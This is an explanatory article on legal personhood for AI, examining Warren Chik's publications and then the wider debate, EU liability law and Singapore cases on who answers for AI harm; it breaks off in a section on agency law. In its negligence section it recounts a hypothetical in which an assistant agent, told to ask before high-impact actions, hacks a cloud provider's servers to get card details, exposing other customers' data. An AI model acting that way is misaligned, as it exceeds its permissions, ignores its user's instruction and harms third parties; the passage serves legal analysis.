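# Warren Chik and the question of legal personhood for AI systems and robots

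## Has Warren Chik taken a position on legal personhood for AI?

A legal person is anyone or anything the law allows to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. A natural person is a human being, who has this status simply for being human. A juridical person is a non-human entity, such as a company, that the law makes a legal person. A company can own a warehouse, owe tax on it and take the tenant to court. The debate about AI is over whether some AI systems or robots should also become juridical persons. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a version of this idea, in which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons".

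Legal personhood is separate from consciousness and from moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake. A company is a legal person with no inner life, while a dog can suffer but is still property under the law of most countries. So someone can favour legal personhood for an AI system they think feels nothing, or oppose it for one they think can feel. Chesterman (2026), a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues that even if superintelligence arrives, legal personality may depend less on how sophisticated the machines' thinking is than on whether humanity can preserve its own "moral and institutional sovereignty".

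Warren Chik is an associate professor of law at Singapore Management University who writes on data protection, information technology law and AI. His January 2026 CV (Singapore Management University, 2026) lists no work devoted to legal personhood for AI, in the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal* or elsewhere. This finding is based on titles and abstracts, so one of the long works he has co-written could still contain a passage on the subject.

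To take a position on legal personhood for AI, Chik would have to say whether an AI system should itself be able to hold rights or owe duties. He could want AI regulated, or want someone to pay compensation when it goes wrong, without answering that question.

### His career and publication list

Chik worked in Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers from 1996 to 2003, first as a deputy public prosecutor and then as a state counsel in international affairs. He joined Singapore Management University in 2005 and now directs its Law Academy. From 2019 to 2024 he was deputy director of the university's Centre for AI and Data Governance, since renamed the Centre for Digital Law, which gave him ready opportunity to address legal personhood for AI. For the last two of those years he was also the main investigator on the grant that funded the centre and its projects.

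Chik has published mostly on other subjects. His CV lists 23 entries under law journals, nine of them in the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal*. Those nine cover generative AI and personal data, the Personal Data Protection Act (twice), copyright (three times), spam, sports arbitration and airline alliances. Two of his 67 listed talks come a little closer. In April 2022 he spoke to government lawyers on "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Law", and in January 2024 he spoke on legal issues in developing and deploying generative AI. Either talk could have touched on personhood, though neither title suggests it.

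The CV is also incomplete. It omits a 2025 article on AI training in the *Rutgers Law Record*, which Chik wrote with his university colleague Florian Gamper. It lists his chapter in the 2021 edition of *Law and Technology in Singapore*, which Chesterman co-edits, but not the 2025 edition, for which the bookseller Marsden Law Book still lists Chik as the author of chapter 3. It also predates a new edition of his textbook, published in July 2026. None of these titles mentions personhood, but the gaps make the CV weaker evidence that he has not written on the subject.

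### Who holds the rights and who owes the duties

The fullest argument in his AI writing concerns property. Chik (2021), in *The future of personal data protection law in Singapore*, considered the case for treating personal data as something the individual owns. The chapter began as a talk at a December 2019 conference on AI and commercial law, which led to the book that Chan and Yip (2021) introduce in *AI, data and private law*. His CV lists the chapter under the talk's title, so the chapter can be mistaken for a separate work.

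According to Duarte's (2022) review of *AI, Data and Private Law*, Chik argues that EU law has drifted towards a property view of personal data by strengthening people's control over it. Owners can exclude others from a thing and control what happens to it, and Chik finds counterparts to both powers in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The rules on consent and the right to erasure allow people to stop others from processing their data. The right to portability allows them to choose who processes it by moving it from one service to another.

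The practical attraction of treating personal data as property is that property rights bind everyone, whereas a contract binds only the people who made it. This weakness of contracts came up at the 2019 conference in connection with another speaker's paper. Kareyst Lin, who reported on the conference for the university, gives the example of Facebook passing a user's data to an outside firm, which has no contract with the user and so owes them no contractual duty. A property right would still bind that firm. According to Duarte, Chik acknowledges that neither Singapore's legislature nor its recognised interpretative bodies support treating personal data as property.

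Duarte is not persuaded by the European part of this argument, because EU law treats control over personal data as a fundamental right, which people can have without owning anything. She adds that property rights are not the only rights that bind everyone, since the International Court of Justice described basic human rights in 1970 as obligations that states owe to the whole international community. She acknowledges that her objection is weaker in Singapore, where the Personal Data Protection Act does not necessarily rest on a fundamental right. Property rights there might give people protection they do not already have. Yip Man, another contributor to the book, rejected the property approach and proposed that those who hold people's information should owe them duties of loyalty, much as doctors do to patients.

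In Chik's scheme, individuals own their data, and everyone else, including a company that runs an AI system, has to respect that right. Chik therefore proposes to change the legal status of data, but nothing in the argument as Duarte presents it changes the status of the AI system. Other people wrote the chapters in the same book on liability for self-driving cars, negligence in medical AI and contracts made by algorithms.

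The word "person" does appear in the title of Chik's 2024 journal article, where it means a human being, whose interests he sets out to protect. *Generative artificial intelligence* (Chik, 2024) deals with threats to personal data and with "false narratives about the person". A chatbot inventing a criminal record for a real individual would be one example. The article explains how generative AI works and why it creates these problems, examines existing and expected law, and suggests "legal and non-legal measures". The abstract does not specify whether developers, platforms or users should carry the burden of those measures.

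One might expect responsibility to be a more pressing question in healthcare, because an AI system can contribute to a diagnosis that injures a patient. Chik and Sugumaran (2024), in *Legal governance of artificial intelligence in healthcare devices and services in Singapore*, list four main benefits of AI: it may do things beyond what a "natural person" can do manually; make detection and diagnosis more efficient and accurate; reduce risk and, over the long term, cost; and, in suitable cases, need very little human involvement, which is useful where a disease could spread. They describe AI as both a form of administrative support and a clinical decision-making tool, "with or without human oversight".

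That last phrase comes closest to the personhood debate. If no human oversees the tool and it harms someone, there may be an accountability gap, meaning that existing law makes no person answer for the harm. A legislature could close that gap without changing the software's legal status, for example by placing the duty on the hospital or the manufacturer. Chik and Sugumaran do not allocate liability to anyone in their abstract. They use "natural person" to compare what a machine can do with what a human can do by hand, not to contrast natural persons with artificial ones.

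Chik's work with Gamper concerns federated learning, a way of training AI that leaves data with the organizations that hold it rather than copying it all to a central server, as is usual. The developer sends an untrained model to each organization, such as a hospital or bank, which trains its copy on its own records and sends it back. The developer then combines the trained copies into a single model.

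*Ethical considerations and legal issues relating to federated learning*, a 2024 book chapter by Chik and Gamper, covers the fairness and transparency of federated learning systems, data protection, intellectual property, and "legal ownership and rights to the system and output". Ownership of output can raise the question of personhood, since one could ask whether the system itself might own what it produces. The phrase "ownership and rights to the system" implies that somebody owns the system, but a lawyer can discuss who owns an AI system without ruling out personhood for it, just as a company is a legal person even though shareholders own its shares.

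Chik and Gamper make a more definite claim in their later article, *Can Federated Learning Solve AI's Data Privacy Problem?* (2025). They argue that training an AI system on personal data does not in itself infringe data protection rights, provided that the data stays secure from abuse, by which they mean any use other than training. They reason that training reveals nothing about a particular individual, and that information about someone comes out only when the finished system is applied to a particular case. They think the GDPR can be read this way. If so, whether federated learning complies will depend largely on how secure the data is.

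They are much less hopeful about how far federated learning will spread. Intellectual property law can block data sharing even where data protection law does not, legal uncertainty deters organisations, and few now use the technique with other companies. They suggest a regulatory regime, possibly with licences, to help organisations share data. In this argument, the AI system is the thing being trained, and the parties are individuals with data protection rights, developers who want to train models, organisations that hold data, and regulators who might help.

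### Automated contracts and the textbooks

If Chik has discussed personhood in his work, a textbook is a likely place for it, and contract law is a likely context. When two computer programs make a deal that no human has looked at, a court has to decide who is bound. It can use attribution, which treats what a system did as the act or responsibility of a human or company. The program itself could be a party to the contract only if it were a legal person.

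*Information and communications technology law in Singapore* (Chik and Saw, 2020) has chapters on electronic transactions and commerce, internet content, computer crime and data protection. Roger Brownsword (2020), reviewing the book, lists electronic transactions among the fields that legislation now dominates. He regards e-commerce as one of the easier cases for regulators, since it was fairly simple to declare electronic contracts enforceable in principle. He also notes that ordinary common-law principles still matter, and cites *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal on automated trading. He does not mention an argument about the personhood of software, but this is only weak evidence that the book contains none, because he had about two pages to review 480.

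*Information and communications technology law in Singapore (2nd edition)* (Chik and Saw, 2026) is longer still, at 704 pages, and describes the law as of 2025. Chik and Saw identify the arrival of generative AI in late 2022 as a major development since the first edition. They also highlight new laws on intellectual property, scams, and the misuse of personal information and cybersecurity tools. They do not list personhood among these changes. A textbook of this kind might well include a paragraph on personhood in the chapter on contracts, though, and if this one does, the finding about Chik's record would have to change.

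### Remarks on trust and profiling

Chik's public remarks are looser than his published work. At the December 2019 conference, Lin reports, he said that in matters such as personal data "we don't treat AI as god". He was talking about trust. Religion can rely on faith, he said, but people need something more substantial before they trust a digital system, and it is hard to trust what one does not know. He wanted organisations to engage users on the issues. His remark that AI is not treated as a god does not rule out legal personhood for it.

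He then discussed profiling, saying that an AI system holds facts such as a name and address but also "forms its own knowledge of your identity". He was describing social media feeds, where algorithms collect data on people's interests and browsing, build a profile that may be right or wrong, and choose articles and links to match. He said this then affects how those people think, and summed up the risk as "AI can mold human behaviour".

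In context, these phrases describe a statistical profile and its effects, though on their own they can sound as if Chik credits AI with a mind. Television advertising also moulds behaviour, and the law usually responds by regulating advertisers. Chik similarly noted that regulators had seen a need to control how AI uses data. Lin's report then gives the example of Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods, whose criminal provisions on creating, using or altering bots to spread false information apply to the people behind the bots.

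The page for Singapore Management University's 2020 podcast *Artificial Intelligence & data protection in Singapore* quotes Chik as saying that the public must understand what AI is being used for, and that AI should be accessible, "fair and non-discriminatory". These demands apply to whoever builds or deploys a system. Singapore Management University's *Warren Chik on AI's regulatory challenges* (2019) gives only the topic of his August 2019 radio interview, which was the legal, regulatory and ethical challenges of AI and big data.

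The university, rather than Chik, wrote the more suggestive lines on the podcast page. In its summary, it asks how far AI should be allowed to manage information independently, and concludes that in certain situations AI "must not be left to run alone". Even if Chik agrees, that sentence is about supervision, which is compatible with legal personhood. Companies are legal persons, though they act through directors and staff.

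## Should AI systems be legal persons in the way that companies are?

People who want legal personhood for AI usually argue that if a legislature can make a company a legal person, it can presumably do the same for a machine. But incorporation makes several separate changes, and some of them suit an AI system much better than others.

### What incorporation does

Suppose a few friends want to run a warehouse. If they start trading without registering a company, they are the parties to every contract, and a customer whose goods burn can sue them for everything they own. Registering a company creates a new legal person. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) explains that a company can own property and go to court, and can typically also make contracts, take on debt and commit crimes.

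The friends then put money into the company in exchange for shares. The money and the warehouse it buys now belong to the company. Lawyers use the term "asset partitioning" for keeping an entity's property and debts separate from those of its owners. If one of the friends goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the warehouse. The company's own creditors have first claim on the warehouse.

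A company cannot sign a lease or drive a forklift, so directors and employees act for it. Most countries require directors to be human, though some allow another company to serve.

The last feature is limited liability. A friend who paid S$10,000 for her shares can lose that S$10,000, but the company's creditors cannot take her house. Limited liability is a separate choice from personhood, since some countries also allow companies whose members have unlimited liability. Legislators accept the risk to creditors because the cap encourages investment, and they attach conditions to it. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, lists several in *AI and the Law* (2025): a limited company must register, disclose its directors and the people who control it, and file annual accounts. Courts can also disregard the company's separateness when someone has abused it, which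 is called "piercing the corporate veil".

### Trying the same steps on an AI system

The law can easily create new kinds of legal person. New Zealand has made a river a legal person, and some temples in India have the same status. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could give AI systems personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. It would be harder to define the AI person, because software can run as thousands of copies at once. A legislature would have to decide whether the person is the model, each copy, or the robot that a copy controls. The Law Commission notes that AI persons would need some means of identification, just as humans have names and birth dates.

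Giving an AI system its own assets is harder. Shareholders fund a company because they own it and hope for a return. A robot has no savings, so its maker or owner would have to supply the money, and the money could run out. Chesterman points out that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

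Low, Wan and Wu ask in their 2022 article, *The Future of Machines*, whether the practical grounds for corporate personhood extend to AI, and "answer resoundingly no". They object that personhood would put the assets of manufacturers, programmers and users beyond the reach of people the system injures. This would create moral hazard, because people take more risks when somebody else bears the loss. Their later chapter, *Property/Personhood and AI* (2024), adds that the demand for asset partitioning does not apply to AI systems in the way it does to companies.

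The warehouse example suggests one reason why. The friends were pooling their money and needed to keep it separate from their private affairs. An AI developer is normally already a company with its own pooled money. Making its product a separate legal person would not pool anyone's money, and the main effect would be to keep victims from reaching the company's funds.

A defender of personhood can reply that companies already do this, for instance when they put a risky business into a subsidiary with very little money. Low and colleagues answer that this is no reason to compound a known problem. The defender's reply also weakens the case for personhood, because if a subsidiary can hold the robot, its bank account and its insurance, the benefits of partitioning are available without making the robot a person. Chesterman is open to corporate structures for AI systems, provided that any limit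 on liability is transparent and follows the rules that already bind companies.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to the people who act for a company. When a fine on a company works, it is because directors, managers and employees respond to it. Low and colleagues therefore call companies socio-technical systems and AI systems purely technical ones, and argue that AI personhood would dilute criminal liability "to a vanishing point". The Law Commission lists a contrary argument, that AI systems which can be liable might have an incentive to develop safely. But Chesterman noted in 2020 that a fine would shape an AI system's behaviour only if the system were programmed to seek economic gain without regard for the criminal law itself. Developers could perhaps build a system to avoid fines, but then the developers are the people to deter, and existing law can reach them.

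In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. Vital was not a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm's managing partner later conceded that it only had observer status. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could let AI serve as a director, officer or partner in its own right. However, he assumes AI that has acquired self-awareness and agency, and he thinks this would be desirable only if AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool.

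Limited liability would also need safeguards. Courts sometimes pierce the corporate veil, holding the people behind a company liable for its debts. They might do the same for an AI person, but they may find no rule that lets them do so with a new kind of legal person. The International Tin Council, which a group of states used to try to control the world tin market, is a discouraging precedent. It borrowed money, the price of tin collapsed, and it could not pay its creditors. When the creditors turned to the member states, the House of Lords could find no rule that made the states pay. A legislature could write a veil-piercing rule for robots in advance, but the rule would help only if there were a solvent human or company behind the robot.

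### The case for an "electronic person"

Victoria Phua, a student at Chik's university, argues for personhood. She wrote the argument for Singapore Management University's Law and Technology class, and LawTech.Asia published it with a note that the views are hers alone. She proposes making "strong AI" a "quasi-person" or "electronic person". She uses the term "strong AI" as the philosopher John Searle does, for a computer that understands things and has other mental states. She does not claim that such systems exist or are likely.

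Phua's argument begins with contracts. Courts can treat software as the user's tool, which works well when the software only passes on terms that a human has chosen. She thinks it works less well when the system chooses the terms, because it is then unclear what the user agreed to. Treating the software as the user's agent raises a different problem, because an agent must consent to the role and owe duties to the person it acts for. Critics say that something without legal personality can do neither.

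An electronic person could do both. Phua argues that this status would also spread risk more fairly among manufacturers, owners, users and customers than a rule that blames the user for every mistake. A user could sue the system for breaching its duties, and an outsider could sue it for losses from a deal it had no authority to make. She sees the status as purely functional, like a company's, so it would not give machines human rights. She also considers it compatible with the European Union's "human-centric" approach to AI.

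Phua accepts that the objections to the company analogy are persuasive for weak AI, which is typically a company's product. But she says strong AI would be self-aware and autonomous and would probably operate across several organisations, so it might be unclear which of them should answer for it. A milder version of this problem can arise without strong AI. The Law Commission describes a hospital that uses a diagnostic system but had little control over its design, and a data supplier that never meets the patient but may have greatly influenced the result. The patient might come to harm even if everyone involved acts reasonably.

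This is the best argument for addressing accountability gaps, but a weaker one for personhood. Chesterman thinks people often overstate the gaps, and points out that trading algorithms already make contracts with each other on behalf of humans and companies. He has also outlined a middle course in which a trading or logistics system has "agency status" and can act for a human but never in its own name. That would meet much of Phua's concern about contracts. None of her reasons explains where an electronic person would get its money, and anyone who sued it could recover no more than it owned.

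### A hypothetical robot with S$50,000

The following example is hypothetical. A delivery robot causes S$400,000 of loss to a shopkeeper. The robot is a legal person and owns S$50,000.

| Who has to pay | Shopkeeper receives | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| The robot alone | S$50,000 | S$350,000 |
| The owner, who can afford it | S$400,000 | S$0 |
| The owner, with compulsory insurance of S$500,000 | S$400,000 | S$0 |

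If only the robot is liable, the shopkeeper bears seven-eighths of the loss. If the owner is also liable, the shopkeeper can collect S$50,000 from the robot and S$350,000 from the owner, or everything from the owner, so the robot's personhood makes no difference to the total. However, the owner may not have the money.

Compulsory insurance deals with that, assuming the policy covers this kind of loss, and the robot can remain ordinary property. But liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes, so the legislature must still make somebody liable. If the policy had a limit of S$500,000 and the loss were S$600,000, the last S$100,000 would again depend on the owner's own money.

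The example also shows moral hazard. Suppose a S$60,000 sensor would have prevented the accident. An owner who stands to lose only the robot's S$50,000 saves S$10,000 by leaving the sensor out, even if the accident is certain to happen, while an owner liable for the full S$400,000 buys it. An insurer would have reason to require the sensor or charge a higher premium without it.

Personhood has one possible benefit for the shopkeeper. If the owner goes bankrupt owing money to others, asset partitioning could keep the robot's S$50,000 away from those creditors. But a legislature could require a larger compensation fund without making the robot a person. Chesterman wrote that if damages came from a central fund, "personality" would be "a mere formality".

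### Usefulness and moral worth

The arguments so far concern what Chesterman calls instrumental reasons for personhood, where the law recognises a person because doing so is useful. He contrasts these with inherent reasons, which rest on the entity's moral worth. The two kinds of reason require different evidence. A robot's lack of money is a serious objection to making it liable for damage, but it would not be a reason to deny personhood to a being that could suffer and needed protection.

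In his January 2026 draft, Chesterman concludes that neither instrumental nor inherent reasons are yet sufficient. Instead of the instrumental case for personhood, he would rather strengthen existing law by making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security against possible harm. On the inherent case, he warns against the "android fallacy", Neil Richards and William Smart's term for the temptation to see a moral agent in anything that behaves socially. Passing for human in conversation shows that a machine can deceive people, but does not show that it is aware. He would want evidence that a machine experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain why it acts, and he finds none.

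Even good evidence of a mind might not persuade a court to grant personhood. When campaigners sought the release of the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko, American courts acknowledged the animals' intelligence but refused them personhood because rights come with duties. Critics replied that infants have no duties but are still legal persons.

Chesterman sometimes claims more than he needs to, as when he writes that machines "do not suffer". It is hard to be sure of that if, as he also says, humans do not yet understand consciousness even in themselves. His conclusion requires only that nobody has shown an AI system to be conscious. Low and colleagues are more careful, finding "as yet no moral basis" for AI personhood. In the same article they reject property rights in personal data, an approach Chik had considered in 2021.

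### What the European Parliament asked for

Much of the argument about "electronic persons" goes back to paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Despite its title, the document was a resolution without the force of law. Paragraph 59 asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all possible legal solutions when it assessed the impact of a future law on robots.

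Electronic personhood was the last of the six options listed. The other five dealt with compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a register linking each robot to its fund. One would have limited the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users if they paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance, so even limited liability did not require making the robot a person.

Paragraph 59(f) concerned a status, to be created "in the long run", that would make "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Electronic personality might also apply where robots made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with third parties. The Parliament wanted the definition of smart robots to include "at least a minor physical support", which seems to exclude chatbots.

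The resolution created no such status. In another paragraph, the Parliament said that, for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". An annex lists what the Parliament wanted in the Commission's proposal. Its part on civil liability recommends compulsory insurance and a fund but does not mention electronic persons.

Phua reports that in 2018 more than 150 European experts told the Commission in an open letter that legal personality for robots was inappropriate under any legal model. They argued that if robots' legal status were modelled on that of natural persons, robots would acquire human rights. A status modelled on that of companies or trusts would require humans to direct or manage the robot, and the experts said that a robot with legal personality would have no such humans behind it.

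### What followed in European law

The European Parliament then dropped the idea. On 20 October 2020, it voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to pass the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, which states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Members reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Where nobody can trace the harm to a particular decision, the law can make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable.

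In this resolution, which was also only a request, members compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car. They wanted operators of high-risk systems to be liable without proof of fault and to carry compulsory insurance, much like the arrangement in the last row of the table above. For other systems, a court would presume the operator was at fault unless the operator proved it had taken proper care.

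The Commission responded in September 2022 with a narrower proposal, the AI Liability Directive. According to the European Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*, the directive would have created a rebuttable presumption to help victims prove that an AI system caused their loss. It would also have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and its notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October.

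The EU's revised product liability rules did become law, as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive under which producers are liable for defective products without proof of fault. The new directive covers damage to natural persons and, according to a European Parliament summary, extends the definition of a product to software. So the EU has dealt with AI by widening the category of products, which is nearly the opposite of making AI a legal person.

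The directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left out products placed on the market on the 9th. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date, but some guides, such as Product Law Perspective (2026), still give the old one.

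Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog article for small businesses (Januschewsky, 2026).

The directive also does not cover some losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes the customer bear its AI agent's losses. If the shopkeeper's S$400,000 loss were purely financial, the directive would be of little use to him or her.

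Some European politicians therefore want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of businesses behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over the idea in October 2026.

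### The Law Commission's open question

The Law Commission has been more willing than the European Parliament to keep personhood under consideration. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law*, which aims to raise issues and proposes no reforms, calls legal personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option. It suggests that personality could fill gaps in liability and encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities. It also warns that developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", which is largely the same separation seen from the victim's side.

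If the UK Parliament did want to make AI systems legal persons, it would have to decide which systems qualify. The Law Commission thinks that a spam filter intuitively should not, and finds AI agents a harder case. Scholars have proposed autonomy, awareness and intentionality as tests, but someone would still have to set the threshold. Parliament would also have to decide whether AI persons must have owners, as companies have shareholders, whether those owners get limited liability, and how to punish a system that commits a crime.

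In 2025 the Law Commission concluded that it was not clear that any AI system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality, though it expected the option to receive more attention as the technology improved. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that conclusion may become outdated. The concerns that people could use an AI system's personality to avoid liability, and that the system might have no money to pay damages, depend much less on how capable the systems are.

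Legal personality might offer what the Law Commission calls "a streamlined solution to the immediate problem of liability", but a court would still have to decide what an AI system had done wrong. In a negligence claim against a doctor, the court asks what a reasonable doctor would have done. The Law Commission doubts whether that is the right comparison for a system that may be better than a human at some parts of the job and worse at others.

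## Who answers for harm caused by AI under Singapore law?

One argument for AI personhood is that without it nobody would answer for what AI systems do. This is called the accountability gap, but the term covers three different problems. In some cases, no human or company is liable. In others, one is liable, but the victim cannot identify which one or cannot prove the claim. Much of what people describe as an absence of liability is actually this difficulty of proof. The third problem is that the victim may win the case against a defendant who has no money.

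Singapore has no special rules on liability for AI. In the Singapore chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), lawyers at Drew & Napier reported in May that no case over damages from an underperforming AI system had yet reached court there. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, asked a working group of more than 20 people how far ordinary law covers harm caused by AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) sets out their views. The group included Chesterman and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not Chik. It assumed that AI agents are not legal persons, so its findings bear on how wide the gaps in ordinary law are, but not on whether personhood would fill them.

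### Moffatt v Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and read in a chatbot's answer that people who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt flew at full fare, applied within a week and spent months asking for the money. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon.

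In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed customers a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money.

Air Canada replied that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The well-known phrase about a separate legal entity may therefore be his wording rather than the airline's. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for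 everything on the website, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Legal personhood for the chatbot would not have helped Moffatt, because it would have given the airline a better argument that the customer should sue the chatbot, a program with no money. That argument might still have failed, since companies are usually liable for what their human staff tell customers.

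The Canadian tribunal's decision does not bind Singapore courts, and neither side argued the case in much depth. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms that it never produced.

Philip Jeyaretnam, president of the Singapore International Commercial Court, discussed the Air Canada case in *Adapting Commercial Law for the Advent of AI*, a speech to company lawyers in April 2026 (Jeyaretnam, 2026). He accepted that the result may be "intuitively fair", but thought that treating a chatbot's output as the company's own perhaps "sits uncomfortably" with systems that learn from data and that nobody can easily audit. He asked whether Air Canada could have won by showing that it had trained, tested and monitored the chatbot adequately, or by warning customers that AI systems make things up.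 He left both questions open. If the answer to either is yes, a customer misled by a careful company's chatbot may have nobody to sue in negligence.

### Contract

Someone who sues for breach of contract must show that a contract existed, that the other side broke one of its terms, and what loss followed. A contract claim can be the simplest route for a business that buys an AI system, because the contract can settle in advance who bears which risk. It may also set a measurable standard for the system, such as 80 per cent accuracy.

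Contracts are much less useful to people who are not parties to them, because they ordinarily cannot enforce them. Contracts can also work against consumers. The IMDA group worried that every company in the supply chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with all the risk. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limits some disclaimers, but the group wanted further study of what the limits should be.

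Software that makes contracts itself raises a different difficulty, which the Singapore Court of Appeal faced in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by algorithm. Quoine failed to update some of its systems, the platform lost its outside price data, and B2C2's program fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

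Quoine pleaded mistake, a defence that depended on whether B2C2 had known about the error. No human at B2C2 had been watching, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known. They found that he had not known of any mistake, and upheld the trades. IMDA's paper describes this test as covering the time when the programmer wrote the program, but the Court of Appeal looked at the whole period up to the contract, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* points out. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error.

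So the court resolved a dispute over contracts that two programs had made without making either program a party. But B2C2's algorithm was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. An AI agent may make a choice that its programmer never contemplated. The IMDA group recognised that a company could then use the majority's test to escape responsibility by pointing out that nobody there knew what the agent would do. Mance's test avoids this problem but makes outcomes less predictable, because traders would have to guess what a court would later think reasonable.

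### Negligence

Someone who is not a party to the contract will usually have to sue in negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. In Singapore, whether a duty exists depends on whether harm was foreseeable, whether the claimant and defendant had a close enough relationship, and whether policy reasons count against imposing a duty.

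IMDA's group tested these rules on a hypothetical. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y and has told it to ask her before any high-impact action. One night she tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document held by a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get the card details. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers later lose money to identity theft. According to the agent's written reasoning, Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full.

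Z and its customers would struggle at almost every step of a negligence claim. They have no relationship with Company Y, and a duty to everyone the agent might harm could amount to a duty to the whole world. Company Y may have tested the agent and warned users about unexpected actions. The firm that supplied the browser tool can say its tool worked as intended. Alice gave a sensible instruction, and expecting her to watch the agent all night would defeat the purpose of having one. The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. In that case, nobody would be liable in negligence.

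How often this would happen depends on what a defendant has to foresee, which is generally the type of harm and not the exact way it came about. A company that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might cause financial loss. Many surprising acts would therefore still lead to liability. Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who deploys one has foreseen the risk. That seems too broad as a rule of negligence, since it would make almost any harm foreseeable, but it works better as an argument for liability without fault.

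Proof is the more common obstacle. The cause might lie in the model's training, Company Y's design or Alice's instructions, and the evidence may be a trade secret. Even with full access, an expert may be unable to say how much training data would have been enough. The agent's written reasoning may not match the process that produced the action, even though it reads like an admission of fault. Members disagreed about how new these problems are. Some thought the courts could manage them as they manage other complicated evidence, while others thought AI was uniquely difficult. The majority thought that the common law, with some adaptation, could deal with many cases.

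### Product liability

Under product liability, the claimant only has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The European Union's revised rules will extend this to software, but Singapore has no comparable law. Its rules apply to narrow cases, such as consumer goods that breach specified safety standards, and according to IMDA's group they do not cover losses from AI.

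A broader law might help less than expected. Chambers cites a 2020 Singapore Academy of Law report on self-driving cars, which concluded that proving a software defect involves much the same difficulties as proving negligence.

The group also discussed strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI agent causes even if the company took every precaution. Some members saw a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the 1868 English case about a reservoir that burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. Others did not want to class AI agents as dangerous things. Under one version of strict liability, a designated company would compensate the victim and then recover contributions from others in the supply chain.

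Critics in the group objected that strict liability could be open-ended and that it treats careful and careless developers alike. The first objection is serious, though capping liability or restricting it to high-risk uses would reduce the problem. The second is weaker because a careful developer still has fewer accidents to pay for, just as the robot owner in the earlier example had good reason to buy the S$60,000 sensor.

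### Can software be an agent without being a person?

In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, the principal. If an AI system could be an agent, its deals would bind its user, just as deals made by sales staff bind their company. Samir Chopra and Laurence White have argued that an agent does not need full legal capacity, since a child can make a contract for a parent even when the child could not bind herself.

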